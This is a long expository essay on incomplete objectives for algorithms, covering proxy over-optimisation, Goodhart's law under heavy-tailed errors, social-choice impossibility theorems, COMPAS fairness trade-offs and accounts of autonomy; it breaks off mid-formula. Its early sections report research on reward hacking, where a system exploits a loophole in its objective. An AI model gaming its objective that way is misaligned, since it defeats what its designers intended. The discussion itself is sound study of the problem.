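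The theorem predicts unlimited loss only if neglected attributes can fall without limit. Many real ones cannot, because the law intervenes or users leave the platform, but the lower limit can still be very bad, such as a patient's death. More importantly, the theorem assumes that all the attributes draw on the same resources, so it applies only when more of a neglected attribute means less of something the objective counts. Suppose a council's housing formula omits whether an old woman lives near her friends. If homes near them are just as safe and cost no more, the formula gives the council no reason to house her elsewhere.

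### Revising the objective as one goes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is for a person to revise the objective at regular intervals. At each review, the person works out which attributes would currently add the most utility per unit of resources and puts those in the proxy. In the example, an attribute at level s adds 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.25 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right proxy but kept it too long. At (5, 5, 5, 5), it is 0.1 for all four, and the machine should stop. If it has already gone further, diversity and well-being are the attributes to raise.

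They prove that this procedure improves the outcome at every step under two further assumptions. The machine must be efficient, meaning that it gives up neglected attributes only when doing so increases the proxy, and it must change the world slowly relative to the time between reviews. An inefficient machine might sacrifice a great deal of diversity for slightly more revenue before anyone could react, and in that case switching it off at once gives the best guarantee.

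Another remedy is to make the machine leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Gains in the proxy are then real gains, but someone has to build a machine that avoids affecting a long and partly unknown list of things. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but it also brings the practical difficulties of both.

The reviews also require someone to judge how much well-being currently matters, even though the designers left it out because they could not measure it. The reviewer only has to rank the attributes, which is easier than measuring each one. Similarly, it is easier to notice that a community has become unhappy than to write a formula for its happiness. People would have to keep correcting the objective permanently, but the machine could still rank the posts.

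Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer would have to put into an objective that nobody revises, if a very capable machine judged its actions only by their outcomes. Their lower bound is a quantity that grows as safe outcomes become rarer, divided by the chance that the machine can bring about any particular outcome. A smaller chance raises the bound because the designer has to supply alternatives to safe outcomes that may turn out to be unattainable.

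Whether the bound is prohibitive depends on the figures. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale whose maximum is 1, the corresponding figure for pursuing an arbitrary goal is 0.001, and the chance of attaining any given outcome is at most one in a million. The bound is then about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a small amount of data. Marklund and colleagues argue that in complex environments safe outcomes are so much rarer that the requirement cannot be met. Their main theorem also assumes that nothing about the value of one outcome can be inferred from the value of another. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but people generalise about values more freely than that.

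The same paper contains a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' law. However little information a proxy may carry, some proxy combined with a limited amount of optimisation does better than acting with no information, provided that some uninformed courses of action turn out better than others. This fits the recommender example, in which moderate optimisation was beneficial. The paper also notes that most examples of reward hacking (a system exploiting a loophole in its objective) in the earlier literature were benign, and that designers could usually fix the objective. But Goldilocks' law proves only that a good stopping point exists, and gives designers no way to find one.

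### Goodhart's law and rare large errors

An objective can also include the right thing but measure it with error. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed Goodhart's law in 1975 in a discussion of monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) tried to establish when the law is true. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error, and ask what happens to G when someone keeps only the options with the highest M.

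The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly the probability falls as values become more extreme. Enormous errors almost never occur under a normal distribution (the bell curve), which has a thin tail, but they occur often enough to matter under a power law, which has a heavy one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang first assume that the size of the error is independent of the goal.

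| True goal | Error | Effect on the goal of selecting ever more strictly by the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | It keeps rising, though among the finalists the measure slowly becomes a poor guide |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | It rises and then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | It rises, then falls back to the average for all options |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | It keeps rising, and the measure becomes an almost perfect guide |

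An option with an exceptional score is usually good as well as lucky if the measure's errors are thin-tailed, but if they are heavy-tailed, almost every exceptional score is due to a freak error. Among the options that score high enough to be kept, the worse ones can even score higher on average. Suppose the true goal lies between 0 and 1, the probability of an error of size x falls in proportion to 1/x⁵, and only options scoring at least 10 are kept. The kept options with a true value of 0 score 13.3 on average, while those with a true value of 1 score 13.0. This happens because a worthless option needs a larger error to reach 10, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it.

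Strict selection loses the earlier gains, but it still does no worse on average than choosing at random as long as the error is independent of the goal, because a better option is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass the threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang have to drop independence to get a worse result. In the case they construct, the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection tightens.

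They also offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting a share of the options smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. The limit is roughly the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 per cent for 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and few measures of teaching, health or character come close to that. The rule does not apply to normally distributed errors, for which much stricter selection still helps.

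El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple recommendation algorithm with 100,000 different settings. They scored each setting on a measure that underestimated how far users' tastes would drift towards whatever they had already seen. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the intended goal, yet the setting that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539. They say that this toy model is not compelling evidence about real platforms. It shows how an error can become large when an algorithm changes the people it serves, as in Carissimo and Korecki's process limit.

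*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies errors that depend on the goal. It calls Goodhart's law benign when the measure loses its correlation with the goal among the top options but the goal still rises to its maximum. This happens when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. If the goal has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, raising an already high threshold on the measure by 10 points raises the expected goal by about 8. The gain is about 10 if their covariance is −1 and about 7 if it is 1. In the benign case, an assessor learns little from the exact scores of the top options, but limiting the choice to those options is still worthwhile.

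In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's other case, the error has a power-law tail and tends to be largest when the goal is low, so selecting for high scores does harm by driving the goal towards zero. A thinner tail makes the harm worse. With the threshold at ten times the smallest possible error, the expected goal is about 0.01 for one tail and about 0.001 for a thinner one. A designer therefore needs to check how the error relates to the goal, as well as whether the error has a heavy tail.

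Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI cannot tell in advance where optimisation will turn harmful, and they call for a principled limit on it. Calculating the tail of the error requires a formula for the true goal, and developers who had that formula would not need a proxy. They describe the harmful case as a "plausible default" because human preferences have many aspects that a proxy leaves unconstrained. They argue for this but do not prove it. Being unable to calculate the tail does not show that it is heavy, and it also makes the limit hard to set. They suggest stopping training early or restricting the size of the model, but they give no figure for either.

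In ordinary decisions, rating errors matter much more when there are many options. A family comparing three homes has few chances to choose one that was rated far too highly by mistake. A program that searches thousands of combinations of home, carer and timetable has many, so an error that would hardly affect the family's choice could determine the program's.

### Combining the interests of different people

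So far, the standard for judging an objective has been one person's utility function. An objective for a hospital or a country has to combine many people's interests, and there may be no satisfactory way to do that, even if those interests could be measured perfectly.

Three neighbours vote on whether to spend their money on a lift, a garden or a night carer. Ann ranks them lift, garden, carer. Bill ranks them garden, carer, lift. Cora ranks them carer, lift, garden. By two votes to one, the neighbours prefer the lift to the garden, the garden to the carer and the carer to the lift. Each neighbour's ranking is consistent, but majority voting produces a circle, which no objective function can reproduce.

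The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the difficulty is not limited to majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must follow unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and not simply copy one person's ranking. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points out that AI systems may escape Arrow's theorem, which covers only rules that do not compare how much different people care. If Ann cannot climb the stairs and the others merely like flowers, a rule that takes this into account can choose the lift, but somebody would still have to decide how to compare the neighbours' needs.

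Even when such comparisons are allowed, conflicts remain in population ethics, the study of how good it is for different numbers of people to exist at different levels of welfare. Eckersley reports several theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, one of which uses four conditions that most people find attractive. This theorem can be shown with numbers, on a scale where a life at 100 is superb and a life at 1, 2 or 3 is barely worth living.

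| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 million people at 100 | 1,000 million | 100 |
| Q | 10 million people at 101 and 990 million at 1 | 2,000 million | 2 |
| R | 1,000 million people at 2 | 2,000 million | 2 |
| S | 1,000 million people at 3 | 3,000 million | 3 |

- Dominance Addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a population worse. So Q is not worse than P.
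- Inequality Aversion: if enough people are badly off, sharing welfare equally at a level slightly above theirs is at least as good as leaving a small group far ahead. If 990 million is enough, R is at least as good as Q. If not, some larger number is, and the argument is unchanged.
- Egalitarian Dominance: of two equally large populations, one in which everyone is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other is better. So S is better than R.
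- The Quality Condition: some population of superb lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. If P is such a population, P is at least as good as S.

In a complete ranking, "not worse" means "at least as good". S is therefore better than R, which is at least as good as Q, which is at least as good as P, which is at least as good as S. That would make S better than itself, so no objective function can satisfy all four conditions.

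Familiar formulas each violate one of these conditions. Maximising total welfare ranks S above P, which violates the Quality Condition, and philosophers call this result the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising average welfare ranks P far above Q, which violates Dominance Addition, because everyone in P would be better off in Q and the added people would have lives worth living. Some philosophers therefore reject one of the conditions. Michael Huemer, for example, has defended the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of these answers into a machine while people disagree so widely about them.

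### Objectives that leave some comparisons open

Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use strict objective functions, which rank every pair of outcomes. His examples include autonomous weapons, risk assessment in criminal justice, and software that allocates doctors' time and so can affect how long and how well people live and whether they have children. He extends the conclusion to bureaucracies that apply rigid rules.

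Eckersley recommends objectives that contain uncertainty. One version leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, much as Wang's sets of functions do. He proves that leaving only one comparison open cannot break a circle like the one above. Suppose a program accepts every comparison except the one between P and S. It still ranks S above R, R at least level with Q, and Q at least level with P, so transitivity puts S above P and settles the comparison that was supposed to stay open. At least two of the four comparisons must be left open, which a program could do by leaving P unranked against the other three populations.

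The other version gives each comparison a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that A is better than B. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating them must add up to at least 1, and at least one must be a quarter or more. With a circle of n conditions, at least one probability must be 1/n or more. More data could change which condition is most likely to be violated, but could not bring all the probabilities below 1/n.

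A system whose objective has gaps still needs a way to decide what to do. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for an option that is clearly better, and admits that none is ideal. If the system can estimate how likely each option is to be best, it could take the most likely one when its lead exceeds some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Any such rule will sometimes violate a condition in practice, if only by inaction, but it at least need not sacrifice the same value every time.

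Eckersley argues that the theorems still apply when machines learn their objectives from human choices instead of having programmers write them, if the result is a complete ranking. He also thinks the problem may matter even if today's stakes are small, because many small decisions can add up to an outcome that nobody would have chosen.

Eckersley's conclusion is somewhat stronger than the theorems require. They show that a complete ranking must violate one of the conditions, but an incomplete ranking does not fully satisfy them either. Leaving gaps in the ranking avoids settling a disputed moral question by default, which matters less when the question hardly arises. For example, a program that schedules hip operations has little influence on who will exist in a century. Eckersley conjectures that similar conflicts affect freedom, knowledge and fairness, and others had already proved some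 of those for fairness.

### Two standards of fairness for a risk score

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They concluded that it was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Among those who did, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same proportion of high-risk defendants in each group reoffended.

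Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be correct and that one helped to explain the other. Her proof uses four quantities for each group. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that reoffends. Precision, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend. The miss rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders who receive a low-risk rating. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders who receive a high-risk rating. They are related by

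FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose precision is 0.6 and the miss rate is 0.3 in both groups, but the base rate is 0.5 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. The false-positive rate must then be 0.47 in the first group and 0.20 in the second.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 600 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 300 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 210 | 210 |
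| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 140 | 140 |
| All non-reoffenders | 300 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 0.47 | 0.20 |

Each group has 350 people rated high-risk, of whom 210 reoffend, so the rating is equally reliable in both. The other 140 are rated wrongly, but they are drawn from 300 people who do not reoffend in one group and 700 in the other. If a high-risk rating adds a year to a sentence, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher reoffending rate serve on average about three months longer than those in the other.

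Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. In these records, 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants reoffended within two years. When she counted scores above 4 out of 10 as high risk, as ProPublica had, precision was about equal for the two groups but the error rates differed. Stricter cut-offs gave the same pattern. If precision and miss rates were equal, the difference in reoffending rates alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was wider because the miss rates also differed.

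Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that needs no cut-off. Suppose a score can be read as a probability in each group, so that 40 per cent of the people who score 0.4 reoffend. The average score in each group must then equal its base rate, p, the share of people who reoffend. If non-reoffenders score x on average and reoffenders score y, then x(1 − p) + yp = p. When two groups have different base rates, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only if x is 0 and y is 1, which requires perfect prediction.

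The conflict disappears if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Otherwise somebody has to choose which standard to relax, and Chouldechova describes three options. A court could keep precision equal and equalise the false-positive rates, but in Broward County it would then miss about 70 per cent of the black defendants who reoffend. It could keep precision equal and equalise the miss rates, which leaves the false-positive rates unequal. Or it could equalise both error rates and let precision differ, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each race. She thinks this last approach may be preferable in some cases, but it could treat two defendants with the same score differently because of their race, which many people would consider unfair.

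The identity does not show that COMPAS was fair. Even after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a high-risk rating were 1.72 times as high for black non-reoffenders as for white ones. The records are also a poor measure of reoffending, because they show who came to the attention of the police rather than who committed a crime. In the national figures she cites, American police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If they catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the recorded base rates are wrong, and so are the error rates both sides were arguing about.

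### Whether human judges escape the theorems

The fairness conflict counts against people as much as machines. Chouldechova's identity follows from counting, so it holds for any division of defendants into high and low risk, whoever makes it. Even a careful judge will produce unequal error rates or unequal precision if base rates differ between groups and she sometimes makes mistakes. Replacing COMPAS with judges would not remove the conflict, and could make it harder to see, since each judge may strike a different balance. Chouldechova also notes a large body of research in which data-driven instruments tend to be more accurate than professional judgement, and warns against abandoning them because of bad headlines.

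The reply works nearly as well for population ethics. The theorem applies to any complete and transitive ranking, including a minister's own. People can avoid it by having no complete ranking, but so can a program with gaps in its objective. People can also rank outcomes inconsistently, but then they may approve each step from P through Q and R to S and still regret having left P. Eckersley observes that human supervisors often overlook ethical principles, and that a series of their decisions can lead to a bad outcome.

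The theorems on incomplete objectives concern a decision-maker who pursues a fixed target as far as possible, and people often don't. They consider fewer options than a machine, they tire, and they may abandon a target when its results look absurd. This helps protect values the target omits. Some of that protection comes from being bad at optimising, and it disappears when an organisation makes its staff follow the target strictly. A hospital manager whose bonus depends only on waiting times can neglect everything else as thoroughly as a machine can. Designers can build some of the same protection into a machine by limiting its search or scheduling reviews.

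The remaining case for human choice mostly concerns the objective. Data about reoffending cannot settle whether equal precision matters more than equal false-positive rates. A vendor or court administrator who sets a cut-off without discussing that question still decides it. A legislature could instead decide it in public, as officials can with the distance penalty for donor livers. Someone also has to keep checking for losses that the objective leaves out. Neither task requires a person to decide every case.

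Omissions are another reason to consult the person a decision is about. An elderly woman who sees the nursing home at the top of a council's list can say, without measuring anything, that the list doesn't take her friends into account. If the choice concerns only her life, her answer can correct the objective directly. A defendant can also point out omissions, such as a new job that the score ignores, but he cannot decide how the court should divide its errors between him and other defendants, or between defendants and future victims.

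## Accounts of autonomy and what each says about algorithms

An elderly woman who notices that a council's formula leaves out her friends can help the council reach a better result. Many philosophers think the fact that it is her life is another reason to give her a say. They appeal to autonomy, or self-government, but disagree about what it requires and so about when an algorithm takes it away. Two cases illustrate the disagreement. In one, the woman asks a program to choose between the nursing home, the sheltered flat and her own home, and moves wherever it recommends. In the other, a council official runs the same program and places her in the option it ranks first.

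### Moral and personal autonomy

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg in distinguishing autonomy as a capacity, the successful use of that capacity, an ideal of character, and a right. A hostage still has the capacity to govern her life but cannot use it until she is free. The woman has the capacity in both cases, but when the official moves her without asking, he stops her from using it and arguably violates her right, even if the new home suits her.

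People can also lack control over one matter while running the rest of their lives, or control one matter but little else. Rubel and colleagues imagine Bari, whose community expects her to care for relatives and obey her husband, but who has a lot of freedom in how she does so. A nursing home resident who chooses her own meals but had no say in living there is in a similar position.

For Immanuel Kant, a person acts autonomously when she follows a principle that she could also will as a law for every rational being. Someone who keeps a promise because she accepts that everyone should keep promises is autonomous in this sense, but someone who moves house because she likes gardens is following an inclination. Most writers on algorithms have in mind personal autonomy, which would include the decision to move. It means governing one's life by one's own values, which need not be moral or even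 admirable.

Kant's account therefore gives little guidance on which home the woman should choose or whether she may use a program to choose it, but it does limit what she can hand over. If staying at home would oblige her daughter to give up a job, the woman cannot settle whether that is fair by pointing to the program's output, because holding oneself to a principle means accepting it as a principle. The official faces a stricter demand, because Kant also held that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. An official who moves the woman only to free a hospital bed treats her that way.

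### Endorsing one's desires

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug and also wish that the craving did not move him to take it. If he takes it anyway, he acts on a desire he rejects. Gerald Dworkin built a similar idea into an account of autonomy, and added that a person's endorsement of a desire must be their own and not the result of manipulation or deception.

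On this view, the woman may be fully autonomous when she lets the program choose, for example if she has spent months going over the options and is content, on reflection, to be someone who leaves such things to a machine. A woman who consults the program about everything and despises herself for it would fail this view's test of autonomy. The test works less well for the official, because it concerns how the woman relates to her own motives, and he can move her without affecting them. If she happens to want what he imposes, she passes the test even though he imposed it.

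A more familiar difficulty is that people adjust their desires to what they can get, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences. Rubel and colleagues describe an employee whose boss keeps promoting others over her to avoid losing her skills. She gradually decides that the management jobs were unattractive anyway. The woman might do the same if the council had told her for years that it could not pay for home visits. She would then want the nursing home and be happy to want it, so she would pass Frankfurt's test. A program that predicted her preferences perfectly would recommend the nursing home, but its accuracy would not show that the preference was hers in any deeper sense.

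John Christman explains autonomy by looking at the history of a person's values. As Rubel and colleagues describe his account, an autonomous person must be competent, meaning that she can reflect critically on her values and form effective intentions to act on them. Her values must also be authentic, meaning that she would not feel alienated from them after sustained reflection that included how she acquired them. She is alienated from her values if she finds that they do not fit any account of her life she could accept.

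Whether the woman's wish for the nursing home is autonomous then depends on how she would react to learning that the council's budget had shaped it. She might say that she has grown to like the idea, or she might feel that she had talked herself into it. A program could not learn which from any questionnaire filled in on the day of an assessment. Since Christman's conditions concern only the woman's psychology, they also do not easily explain why it is wrong for the official to move a clear-headed woman who objects throughout.

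### Options, independence and social position

Joseph Raz held that an autonomous person needs the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. The official leaves the woman with one option and takes away her independence, so she is not autonomous in this matter even if she is delighted with the result. When she consults the program herself, she can meet all three conditions. An "adequate" range is hard to define because having many options is not enough. Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit who has plenty of choices but plainly lacks autonomy, since he can decide only such things as whether to eat now or a little later.

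Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar edited a collection of essays called *Relational Autonomy* in 2000, and the phrase now covers a family of accounts. These accounts all start from the idea that people develop their values and abilities through relationships with others. Some philosophers in this group treat good relationships as a cause of autonomy, while others, such as Marina Oshana, treat a person's social position as part of autonomy itself. As Rubel and colleagues present Oshana's view, whether a person governs her life depends on her status and the opportunities open to her as well as her psychology.

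A relational theorist would want to know more about the woman before judging her use of the program. If her children would overrule any answer they disliked, consulting the program is a formality. If they would support whatever she decided, relying on them and on the program need not make her less autonomous. In the official's case, theorists who hold the stronger relational accounts would object to the arrangement as well as the decision, because he would have authority over where she lives even if he always used it as she wished.

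The accounts differ most sharply when the official's program places the woman in exactly the home she would have picked, and she is pleased. Frankfurt and Christman find nothing wrong with her desires, while Raz and Oshana object that the choice was never hers. Raz and Oshana seem to be right about why the council should have asked her. But Frankfurt and especially Christman explain better why asking is not enough if years of refusals have worn her down. Rubel and colleagues combine the two approaches because they think both mostly support the same moral and legal claims.

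Relational accounts also risk giving officials a new excuse to ignore people's wishes, on the grounds that poor circumstances can distort them. The better response to an adaptive preference is usually to improve the options and ask again. If the council offers to pay for home visits and the woman still prefers the nursing home, there is much less reason to doubt her. Deciding on her behalf that she must really want to stay at home would impose a choice on her, just as her limited options did.

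### Delegation as an exercise of autonomy

People can sometimes protect their autonomy by giving up some control. Dworkin's example was Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. In *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, Danaher (2019) gives the modern example of a program he used to block distracting apps while he wrote the chapter. He adapts Raz's three conditions of autonomy by treating them as matters of degree and counting weakness of will and procrastination as interference from within, so some outside constraint can increase a person's autonomy overall.

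Danaher doubts that everyday tools do much damage to the ability to plan, since people use them to carry out plans they already have. The effect on options is mixed. A map app that highlights one route may leave its user with only one real choice, but a film service that listed ten million titles at random would be no better. He acknowledges that psychologists disagree about how much having too many options hinders people. His main concern is independence, because companies keep control of the tools that people come to rely on. For example, an insurer that offers a discount to drivers who accept monitoring may end up penalising those who refuse.

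Danaher identifies two mechanisms that he considers distinctive. The first is "hypernudging", the legal scholar Karen Yeung's word for nudges that software adapts to each person and keeps updating. A nudge arranges options so that people tend towards one of them, such as by putting fruit at eye level. The second is micro-domination, a term Tom O'Shea coined for the situation of disabled people who depend on others' decisions about when they get up, wash, eat and go out. Each decision is too small to take to a tribunal, but together they govern the person's life. Danaher thinks a network of apps that choose routes, news and films could have a similar effect. He cites Janet Vertesi, an expert on large datasets who tried to hide her pregnancy from online advertisers. Her efforts to avoid leaving a trace got her behaviour flagged as potentially criminal.

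O'Shea's case is much stronger than Danaher's extension of it. A person who needs help to get out of bed cannot dismiss the helper, whereas Danaher insists that people still have considerable power to refuse these apps. The comparison becomes convincing when refusing is difficult, for example if software at the nursing home decides when a carer comes to the woman's room.

Danaher accepts much of the sceptical objection that families, churches and advertisers have always steered people, and that software may only replace worse influences. The Catholic Church once shaped Europeans' choices from birth to death, and he thinks their options are more varied now. But he thinks the speed and scale of algorithmic influence are new, and that this influence can change before anyone has noticed it. This is plausible, though he does not measure how much less people control their lives as a result, and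 he concludes only that things "may genuinely be different this time."

He advises people to accept help with important goals that involve many complicated options, and to think twice about using tools for trivial tasks they can easily do themselves. By that standard, using a program to help choose a home is a good idea. Three things can still turn such help into a loss of autonomy.

One is manipulation, as when the program's vendor earns a hidden commission from some nursing homes and ranks them higher. The woman agreed to follow advice about her own interests, but the vendor has given her advice that serves its own. Christman's account leads to the same verdict, provided she would find it unacceptable to have formed her beliefs this way. An openly declared commission would be different, because she could allow for it or go elsewhere.

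Adaptive preferences are harder to detect because they can form without anyone being deceived. A program that asks a person how much she values independence at least starts from her answer. A program that predicts her wishes from what similar people accepted may infer that they prefer nursing homes, even though the council had offered them nothing else. It would then recommend nursing homes to people who might have wanted something different.

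Delegation can also fail because it cannot be reversed. Odysseus told his crew to ignore his pleas, but only until the ship had passed the sirens, and he understood what he was giving up. Binding oneself for a limited time and a known purpose is compatible with autonomy. Giving up the tenancy of one's home on a recommendation is much more dangerous, because a mistake may be permanent. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, add that over-reliance can be forced or passive. It is forced if the council accepts applications only through the program, so the woman has not really delegated anything. It is passive if she stops checking the advice because she trusts it too much or is tired of managing it. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* argues that people who let machines decide for them also lose the practice through which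 they learn to judge.

### Authenticity in decisions made with algorithms

Someone can freely delegate a decision and still act against her own values. Karlan treats this as a separate problem in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*. On the account he uses, a decision is authentic if it fits the ideals that the person sincerely and reflectively accepts when she acts. A philosopher who believes in the academic life but becomes a corporate lawyer for the money has chosen freely but inauthentically. Someone could also be forced to do what her values recommend.

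In one of Karlan's cases, a hiring manager called Hallie receives more than 250 applications and uses software to reduce them to 15. She interviews six people and hires one who does the job well. But Hallie is committed to fairness, and the software may have rejected equally good candidates because of an irrelevant feature of their CVs. If it did, her decision went against her values without her knowing. In a variant, a human assistant makes the first selection, and when Hallie questions him, he says he wants "the right kind of people". She is appalled and ignores his list. In the original case, she could not question the software, and its vendor treats its workings as a trade secret.

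Karlan argues that inauthentic decisions are most likely when a person facing a complex problem makes the decision herself but relies on an opaque algorithm she knows little about. He recommends using such tools sparingly, learning in general terms how they go wrong, and choosing models simple enough to inspect. He thinks that for a decision as important as a career, a quick search should count for less than the views of friends and family. Danaher, by contrast, advises seeking help when the stakes are high, but a person can follow both recommendations if the program sorts the options and she makes up her own mind.

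The four conditions cannot draw every distinction Karlan needs. He imagines Georgia, a graduate student who searches online for articles about whether to leave philosophy for law. In one version, law schools have secretly paid the search company to promote articles in their favour. In another, the search engine works normally and happens to show her the same articles. Karlan wants to count only the first search as seriously objectionable. But the complexity of the problem, the degree of reliance, the opacity of the search engine and Georgia's knowledge are the same in both. The difference is that somebody manipulated her in the first version, and accounts of autonomy already cover manipulation.

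His account also makes authenticity depend on facts that the person could not have known. He describes a doctor, Dahlia, who is committed to respecting her patients' wishes. With an unconscious patient and no relatives to ask, she relies on a program that predicts what such patients want, and the prediction is wrong. Karlan concludes that her decision was inauthentic although she was blameless. It seems more natural to say that she was true to her values and made a mistake, as she might have done if a relative had misinformed her. Either way, what happened to the patient matters more, as Karlan accepts. Similarly, the official who places the woman in a nursing home may regret that the program led him to act against his own principles, but the effect on her matters more because she has to live there.

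### What decision subjects can reasonably endorse

In *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham derive a test from autonomy and the Kantian idea of respect. A system passes if the people subject to it could reasonably endorse it. This is different from testing whether the system is fair. A council that moved every old person into whichever bed was free would treat them all alike, but none of them could reasonably be expected to accept the policy.

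One of the book's main cases is Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin charged over a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including attempting to flee a traffic officer. Before sentencing, the judge ordered a report that included scores from COMPAS, the risk program that ProPublica later investigated. It rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales. Northpointe, the program's developer, keeps the formula secret and had warned that the program was meant to identify offenders who could benefit from intervention. A defendant might reasonably endorse a tool that helps officials find him drug treatment, but it is much less clear that he could endorse its use in deciding his sentence when he cannot examine how it reached its score.

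In the care example, the woman could reasonably accept a system that takes account of the shortage of places and other people's needs, as long as it also gives weight to what matters to residents and somebody corrects its errors. She could reasonably reject one whose weights reflect only managers' preferences. The official can therefore check whether the program passes this test separately from whether it is accurate.

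The test's weak point is the word "reasonably". Reasonable people may disagree about how much safety is worth, and an official can always claim that the woman would endorse her placement if she were being sensible. Because she may not have agreed to something she could endorse, the test is a poor substitute for her consent when she is able to give it and the choice mainly concerns her own life. It is more useful where individual consent cannot settle the matter, as with allocating donor livers or setting criminal sentences. No sentencing policy could require every defendant's agreement, but a policy that no defendant could reasonably endorse is open to a serious objection.

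### Opaque decisions and planning a life

A decision can be accurate and fair and still leave people unable to plan. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that she cannot grasp what causes its outcomes. A factor causes an outcome, roughly, if changing that factor alone would change the outcome or its probability. So when a system is opaque to someone, she cannot tell what she could do differently to change the outcome.

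Vaassen imagines a program called GOV-1 that selects people for government jobs. It is more reliable than any committee or rival program, it has no problematic bias, rejected applicants can have their cases reviewed, and the public trusts it. But nobody can tell how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who hopes for a government job therefore does not know whether to study abroad, improve her marks or stay in the student union. Nor can she judge whether pursuing the job is worth what she would have to give up in friendships, family life or learning the sitar. Making the program more accurate would not help her decide.

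Vaassen thinks that people need to know which changes in the input reliably alter the output, and that researchers can often discover this by testing a system from outside. An applicant does not need to understand everything inside the system, and even an accurate list of which artificial neurons fired would be useless to her. The explanation must also suit the person's circumstances, since moving to another district may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another.

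For the official's program, this would mean telling the woman both her score and what would change the outcome. For example, if the weight on safety is 0.7, she stays at home only if her home's safety rating rises from 6 to about 7.3. She could then ask whether handrails and an alarm would be enough. Such an explanation gives her back some control over a decision that is formally the council's.

Vaassen considers several objections. One is that human committees are also opaque, and sometimes unaware of their own biases. He accepts this and applies his demand to them too. Another is that publishing criteria helps people who can afford to meet them. If GOV-1 favours graduates of expensive universities, revealing this may widen the gap. A third is Goodhart's law, since students may join a debating club only because the program rewards it. The last is that decisions may get worse if experts or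 programs can use only reasons that outsiders can follow.

The debating club example shows a problem with Vaassen's argument. A student who gives up her evenings to satisfy GOV-1 has gained control over whether she gets the job, but the program's criteria now have more influence over how she lives. Vaassen can answer that she at least knows what the program requires and may choose not to do it. That is a fair reply if other employers use different criteria, but a weak one if a single program controls all the jobs. His argument also applies only to things people can still change. COMPAS takes account of a defendant's age at first arrest, which he cannot change, although an explanation might help him argue that the court should ignore it.

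### Maximising people's power to choose

If autonomy matters so much, designers could try to make it the objective. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an AI system that promotes people's power to achieve a wide range of possible goals, without trying to find out which goals they actually have. For each possible goal, the system estimates C, the probability that a person would achieve it if she pursued it, reduced for delay. Her power in bits is

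I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

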